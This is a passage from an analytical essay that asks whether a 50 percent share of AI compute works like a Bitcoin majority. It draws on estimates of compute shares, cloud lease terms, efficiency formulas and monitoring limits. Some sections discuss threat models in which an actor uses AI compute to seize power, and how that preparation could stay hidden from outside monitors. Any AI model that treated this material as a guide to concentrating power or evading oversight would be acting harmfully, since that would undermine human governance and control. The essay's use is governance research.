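| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

Counting blocks gives a fairly direct measure of hashrate, but nobody can measure AI compute this way. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and on assumptions about which generations of chips were inside. The H100-equivalent compares chips only by peak speed. According to Epoch AI (2026), the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. DeepMind may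 well have had more compute than OpenAI.

The total is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's share was 11 percent. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 15 percent. Both figures fit Epoch AI's range of 10 to 15 percent.

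Whether the five developers together had a majority depends on this assumption. Their central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 percent of 16 million but 51 percent of 12 million. Epoch AI thinks they probably had less than half. Still, a regulator who drew a line at 50 percent would need to know how quickly data centres install their chips.

### The same chips in different counts

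Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used them. The chips are part of Amazon's share when compute is counted by owner, but make up about two-fifths of Anthropic's share when it is counted by user. If the two companies acted together, the chips would be part of a bloc that includes everything else either company controls.

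Some compute is hard to assign to any user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and shares the revenue, but OpenAI does not control the machines. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its figure of 1.74 million for OpenAI and estimates that including it would raise the figure by about 25 percent.

| Method of counting | Largest single actor | Several actors together |
|---|---|---|
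| Bitcoin blocks by pool name | Foundry, 27% | Foundry and AntPool, 48% |
| Bitcoin blocks with suspected links | AntPool and linked pools, 32% | The same pools and Foundry, 58% |
| AI compute by owner | Google, 25% | Five American companies, 71% |
| AI compute by user | OpenAI, 11% | Five developers, 38% |

No single actor has half by any of these methods. Whether a group does depends on the method and on whether its members would act together. Bitcoin's pools openly did so on BIP-91 in 2017. The five large chip owners compete, and nothing suggests that they pool their chips as AntPool and its partners seem to pool hashrate. But they are all American, so one government could in principle give them the same order. The seizure plan in *AI 2027* depends on this kind of power.

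The count by user may also change quickly. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naïve illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent and grow their compute a third faster each year than the world does. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. On the same assumptions, it would pass 50 percent after a little more than three years. If they kept renting, none of this growth would appear in the count by owner.

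### Who can take the computing power back

When miners left GHash.io, they took their machines, and the pool lost their computing power. An AI developer that rents chips is like the pool, because it directs hardware that someone else owns. The cloud company is like Carol and can take the chips back. But there are only a few cloud companies, they have signed contracts, and some earn a large part of their income from a single developer.

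Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that the company has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of that however little it uses, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A developer therefore can't switch suppliers the way a miner switches pools. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, finds that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or come with a right to terminate.

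Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, show how an owner can take back rented chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, nearly $45 billion over three years, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, a short lease lets SpaceX reclaim the chips if it needs them to train its own models.

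The two companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their filings and finds that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other. After that, the 90-day notice period applies again, so SpaceX could have the first set of chips back by early April 2027.

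Musk has also claimed a faster way to end the arrangement, writing that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the contract contains such a clause. Its absence may not matter much in an emergency, because SpaceX runs the buildings and could switch the machines off before any contract dispute was settled.

The loss of revenue might deter SpaceX from withdrawing its chips. Carol loses little income by leaving a pool because she can earn about as much in another, but SpaceX received 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models, which is plausible because AI chips are in short supply. The shortage would also make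 it hard for Anthropic to replace the lost capacity. But Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well, so no single owner could stop its work altogether.

A threat to withdraw also works only if the owner disapproves of what the developer is doing. Thousands of miners judged GHash.io for themselves, and enough of them were worried enough to leave that its share fell. With AI chips, a handful of executives would make that judgement, and they might want to take part in the developer's plans.

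*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now intends to set up its own data centres. If it also owned the chips inside them, it would be like MARA's private pool, with no outside owner who could withdraw them. The share of the world's compute that it uses could stay the same while that compute became much harder for anyone to take away.

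## Where the comparison with AI compute fails

If an AI company had more than half of the world's AI compute and owned all its chips, so that no cloud provider could take them back, it would share one advantage with a majority miner. Everyone else combined would have less compute than the company.

### No coalition can match a majority

The best argument for a threshold at one half is that the other actors can outweigh the largest one by combining only while it has less than half of the total. If it has 51 percent, the others have 49 between them, and no merger or treaty can increase that. This is true of chips as well as hashrate, so a government that wanted to keep such an alliance possible would have to act before any actor reached one half.

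Suppose the chips run AI workers, everyone has equally good models, and each H100-equivalent runs ten copies. With 16 million H100-equivalents in the world, an actor with 51 percent of them has 81.6 million workers and everyone else has 78.4 million. The actor could set one worker against each rival worker and have 3.2 million left over.

华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports a forecast by Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. But they are competitors, so neither would necessarily hold a majority alone.

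On a blockchain, having the most compute leads to control because of how mining works. AI compute lacks most of the properties that make this happen, so having the most of it is not the same as being in control.

The comparison between compute and uranium shows how to use an analogy within its limits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix on it. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate compute because large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can withhold physical chips, officials can count chips, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Enriched uranium is similar in most of these respects. But they also point out that compute alone does not determine what an AI can do. Some specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute, and better algorithms reduce the number of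 chips a developer needs. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year in this way. The comparison therefore helps to show that governments can control chips, but it doesn't help them decide how many chips are too many.

### No rule discards the loser's work

The sharp threshold at one half comes from the rule that nodes drop the branch with less work, not from mining itself. A miner with 51 percent of the hashrate finds about 51 percent of the blocks, and would earn that share of the rewards if the network kept both branches and paid for both.

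Some uses of AI resemble the mining lottery but have no equivalent of the longest-chain rule, which lets a majority of miners override the rest. Suppose two sides with equally capable AI agents search the same software for security holes. The side with 51 percent of the compute finds about 51 percent of the holes first, so going from 49 to 51 percent makes little difference.

The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, which is already a majority if countries are the actors. A miner with that share of a blockchain's hashrate could take every reward. By comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models recorded by Epoch AI, or 71 percent, and trained 18 of the 25 largest. The close match with 75 percent is partly luck, because the models date from many different years and the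 companies compete with one another. But the figures provide no evidence that a majority of compute keeps everyone else from developing notable models.

Some AI contests do have their own winner-takes-all rule. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that where AI models compete directly, as in trading or law, a slightly better model may bring its developer far larger profits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more extreme contest, in which the first actor to develop superintelligence uses it to forcibly stop all other AI programmes. That would give the winner more lasting control than any miner has had. But the outcome would depend on who developed superintelligence first and whether they had enough force, so an actor with 20 percent of the compute might succeed even if a rival had 60 percent.

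Without a protocol, holding half of the compute is not a sharp threshold for AI. A particular contest may still have a sharp threshold, but anyone who claims it does has to show where it is.

### Thirty percent against seventy

Every guess at Bitcoin's puzzle has the same chance of success. Some machines make guesses more cheaply than others, but hashrate counts guesses, so it already accounts for the quality of the machine. AI compute, by contrast, measures what a developer puts in. Two developers can run the same number of operations and get very different models, depending on their algorithms and data.

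Suppose one developer has 30 percent of the world's compute and uses it three times as efficiently as everyone else. Its effective compute is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, against 0.7 for the others combined. It outweighs them all with less than a third of the chips. In general, a developer with efficiency e relative to the rest outweighs them if its share α satisfies:

α > 1/(1 + e)

The table translates each efficiency advantage into time, assuming that algorithms improve sixfold a year.

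| Efficiency relative to the rest | Share needed to match the rest | Lead in algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | 4.6 months behind |
| Equal | 50% | None |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 2.7 months |
| 2 times | 33% | 4.6 months |
| 3 times | 25% | 7.4 months |
| 6 times | 14% | 12 months |

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, the paper used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta had trained the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The paper estimated from these families how much capability extra compute adds, and credited the remaining improvement in leading models to better algorithms. It estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about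 sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. At the fiftyfold rate, a threefold advantage is three and a half months of progress.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the leading laboratories were probably within a few months of each other, so a threefold advantage over the closest competitor looks large. A threefold advantage over the average user of the other 70 percent of chips is more plausible, since many of those chips do not belong to leading laboratories.

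More recent evidence also suggests that compute is a poor guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 29,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. Those chips would make up about 0.2 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025.

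Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), though he cannot see their data. Anthropic used less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Yet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on the company's own capability index, against 176.4 for OpenAI's. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration.

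Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for training any one model.

Pilz and colleagues offer the best defence of counting chips. When algorithms improve, smaller developers can build models that only the largest could build before (the "access effect"), but the largest can use the same algorithms to build even better ones (the "performance effect"). If everyone gets each improvement at the same time, the developer with the most compute stays ahead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise predicts that the large cloud companies will quickly adopt any useful innovation.

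An innovator's advantage depends heavily on how quickly competitors copy its improvements. If they copy each one after six months, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the innovator keeps a permanent 2.4-fold advantage and needs 29 percent of the compute to outweigh the rest. If copying takes two months, it needs 43 percent. Data may take longer to copy than methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. A developer that keeps its best data secret might therefore keep much of its advantage after its methods leak, although Patel and Han did not test private data or large models.

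The majority also benefits from scale, because some algorithms work better with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations might improve it fourfold at 10^25. But 70 percent of the world's compute is only 2.3 times as much as 30 percent. If the benefit grows steadily between Davidson's two points, the smaller developer gets about 9 percent less from the technique. Its score in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.82, still above 0.7.

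Differences in efficiency can therefore raise or lower the share of chips a developer needs to outmatch the rest. An efficient developer may need far less than half, but even 60 percent may not be enough for a wasteful one.

### Diminishing returns to training

Counting effective compute as 0.9 against 0.7 still treats each unit as equally valuable. In Ho and colleagues' model, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

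C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, b is the quality of the algorithms, and k averages 0.168. Each doubling of compute therefore adds about 0.12 points. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year from all causes, so doubling the compute equals about two and a half months of progress.

Suppose one actor trains a model with 51 percent of the world's compute and everyone else trains a model together with the other 49 percent, using the same algorithms. The majority's model is ahead by 0.168 × ln(51/49), or 0.007 points, which is about four and a half days of progress. If the actor had 49 percent, it would be four and a half days behind. Even a fivefold advantage in compute, roughly that of the United States over China, is worth only about six months. These figures are rough, since nobody would put all their compute into one model and k comes from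 older models. But passing one half would probably make little difference to a developer.

Returns may diminish less when the developer runs a finished model. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, which may nearly double the output on tasks that split easily into parts. A developer can also spend more compute on a single hard problem. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving even when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. The 81.6 million AI workers therefore make a better case for a compute majority than a slightly larger model does, though they would outnumber the others by only 4 percent.

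### Research that compounds

A wrong guess at Bitcoin's puzzle doesn't help a miner make the next one. A miner whose share falls from 60 to 40 percent has the same prospects as any other miner with 40 percent, regardless of its past hashing. An AI developer whose share of compute falls the same way keeps its trained models, research results and data. It may therefore still be dangerous after losing its majority, and a regulator who looks only at current shares could miss this.

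AI can also speed up the research that improves AI. Davidson describes models in which the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, and r is 1.2. Doubling the research effort leads to 1.2 doublings of efficiency. The same chips can then do 1.2 doublings more research, which leads to a further 1.44 doublings, so progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.8, the successive gains are 0.8 and 0.64 doublings, and progress slows down.

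This threshold, at r = 1, could be very sharp, but r does not measure anyone's share of the world's compute. Davidson thinks the usual estimates of r are slightly too high, because part of the measured improvement comes from using new algorithms with ever more compute. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle how large the correction should be.

If growth does speed up, an actor with a minority share can come to hold most of the total. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* starts from a simple model in which larger economies grow faster. Suppose four countries have 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent of world output, and each grows at a yearly rate proportional to its output, starting at 30 percent for the largest. The largest country has 36 percent of the total after two years, 55 percent after three and 90 percent after 3.3. Its advantage came from being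 the largest at the start, before it had a majority.

Forethought calls this scenario unrealistic in many respects, first because countries that trade goods and ideas also benefit from the growth of the largest. Followers in AI have a further advantage because the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly, by about 13-fold a year since 2023 according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). A country a year behind can therefore buy last year's abilities for less than a tenth of what the leader paid.

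Catching up would be harder if the leader stopped sharing. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that a laboratory staffed by AIs would leak much less than one with human employees, who can leave or spy. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start in AI research and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

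Because gains compound, whoever leads when growth starts to accelerate can be dangerous with less than half of all compute. Timing also matters more than size, since holding 20 percent of compute this year could be worth more than holding 60 percent two years later.

### Rivals who do not combine

Honest miners don't have to trust or even know one another to oppose an attacker. Each extends the public branch because a block anywhere else would earn nothing, so their hashrate adds up without negotiation. AI developers have no such incentive to combine their compute. If five companies each have 10 percent of the compute and train their own versions of much the same model, they do not together have the model that 50 percent could have trained.

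If a fraction c of the others' compute works together against the largest actor, the actor outweighs this coalition when its share of all compute exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is the familiar one half if all the others' compute combines, one third if half of it does, and one fifth if a quarter does. If half combines but the actor uses its compute twice as efficiently as the coalition, the threshold falls from one third to one fifth. Blockchains have a mild version of the same problem, since network delay makes honest miners waste some of their work.

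A worldwide coalition seems unlikely at present. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) describes an intensifying rivalry in which other countries have little say. If an American company came close to a majority, Chinese laboratories would probably not lend their chips to its American competitors. Even allies would have to negotiate a coalition. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and urge democracies to pool their power generation, capital and supply chains. The coalition they want would compete with autocracies, so if it succeeded, it could itself gain the majority of compute that others fear.

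A visible threat might bring rivals together faster than this suggests. Competing Bitcoin pools with most of the hashrate agreed to enforce BIP-91 when they wanted to avoid a split. Combining chips in different places is also becoming easier, because newer training methods need less communication between them. A majority can also be divided, as in the United States, where nobody directs all of the country's chips. A unified actor needs a smaller share to be dangerous when the others are divided, but a country or alliance that cannot act as one may need much more than half.

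### Governments, power and chip supplies

Bitcoin users who reject the miners' choices can change the proof-of-work puzzle, as BIP-110's supporters did, which makes existing mining machines useless on their branch of the chain. Nobody can make AI chips useless this way, but the chips sit in large buildings that need a great deal of electricity, and the state that governs the site can regulate the owner, cut off the power or send in the police. A company with 60 percent of the world's compute may therefore be less dangerous than one would expect from its share.

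States can also restrict the supply of new chips. If an actor has 60 of the world's 100 units of compute and its suppliers stop selling to it, its 60 units will be only 37.5 percent of the total once others have added 60 more. IAPS compares compute to oil and steel production because compute is scarce, concentrated and useful to armies as well as businesses. A few countries control key steps in making advanced chips, which gives them a power over large buyers that no group of Bitcoin users has over a miner.

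These controls work only if the state is willing and able to use them. It might not be if a company supplies the AI systems the government relies on for advice or defence, or if officials want to share in the company's power. The state may also be the actor that other countries fear, and no police force has authority over it. Effective government therefore raises the share of compute a company would need to be dangerous, perhaps so far that no share would be enough, but it gives others little protection from a powerful state.

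*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up its own development, states might take military action to keep a rival from getting far ahead. They would have to strike while they could still stop the leader, so the risk of war could begin when they expected to lose that ability, even if the leader held well under half of all AI compute.

The same work proposes chips that enforce agreed rules. States could, for example, configure them so that a large training run needs approval from several governments. This would give AI compute something like a protocol. The agreement would set the approval threshold, just as a voting system on a blockchain can require two thirds or four fifths of the votes. The rules would cover only the chips that contain the mechanism.

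Blockchain users can protect themselves from a majority by moving to a branch with different rules. This protection has no equivalent in AI, because people cannot leave the world in which a dangerous AI operates.

### Visible blocks and hidden work

A majority attacker can mine in secret but must publish the new branch to benefit from it. Every node can then detect which blocks the branch replaced, and researchers can study the attack for years. Blocks show how miners used their hashrate, though not always who directed it, since pools can disguise their links. With AI compute, by contrast, outsiders can estimate who has the chips but usually can't tell what the chips are used for.

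Outsiders did not know how far ahead Anthropic's internal models were until December 2026, when the company disclosed scores for three of them, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the August model was already almost as good at predicting text as the best Claude model publicly available in December. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, 6.9 points above that public model.

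Even people with privileged access cannot report everything they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A count of chips would miss the kind of compounding research that METR was studying.

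Laws that use the size of a training run as a warning sign have run into a similar problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is exact, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, including some at the frontier. McCandlish says a law based only on this threshold could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. By the same calculation as before, about 2,900 H100s could complete a 10^25 run in 100 days. On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) worries that international agreements may fail if they rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models and that the largest may well exceed 10^26.

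The best reply is that hiding a majority would still be very hard. A cluster of 2,900 chips may escape notice, but millions of chips need many large data centres, which Sastry and colleagues consider detectable. Companies could also reveal more about their internal work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its compute between tasks. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own risk staff's.

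An exchange can see a blockchain reorganisation within minutes. If a developer uses its compute to prepare a seizure of power, outsiders might not learn of it until after the seizure. This secrecy is a reason to set any alarm well below the share of compute at which an actor becomes dangerous, although it does not change that share.

### Chips that keep their value

A successful attack on Bitcoin could make the attacker's own machines worthless, but AI chips would be as useful after a seizure of power as before, because their owner could use them to run the economy it had taken over. Whatever share of compute an attacker holds, it therefore lacks a deterrent that someone attacking Bitcoin faces. This makes a compute majority more worrying than a hashrate majority in this respect, although it does not change what a given share can do.

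An AI company does depend on customers, lenders and suppliers, who might abandon it if an attempt to take power failed. Its chips also age quickly. Patel's forecast assumes that each new generation does three to five times as much work per watt as the last, so an owner who could not buy replacements would soon fall behind. These losses would deter a company less if it expected to succeed.

When the price of bitcoin collapses, every miner's machines lose value, including those of a majority miner. A crash in AI, however, could help the largest chip owner. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals, as happened with the railroads. The largest owner might then acquire more than half of all AI compute while governments were more worried about bankruptcies than about concentrated ownership.
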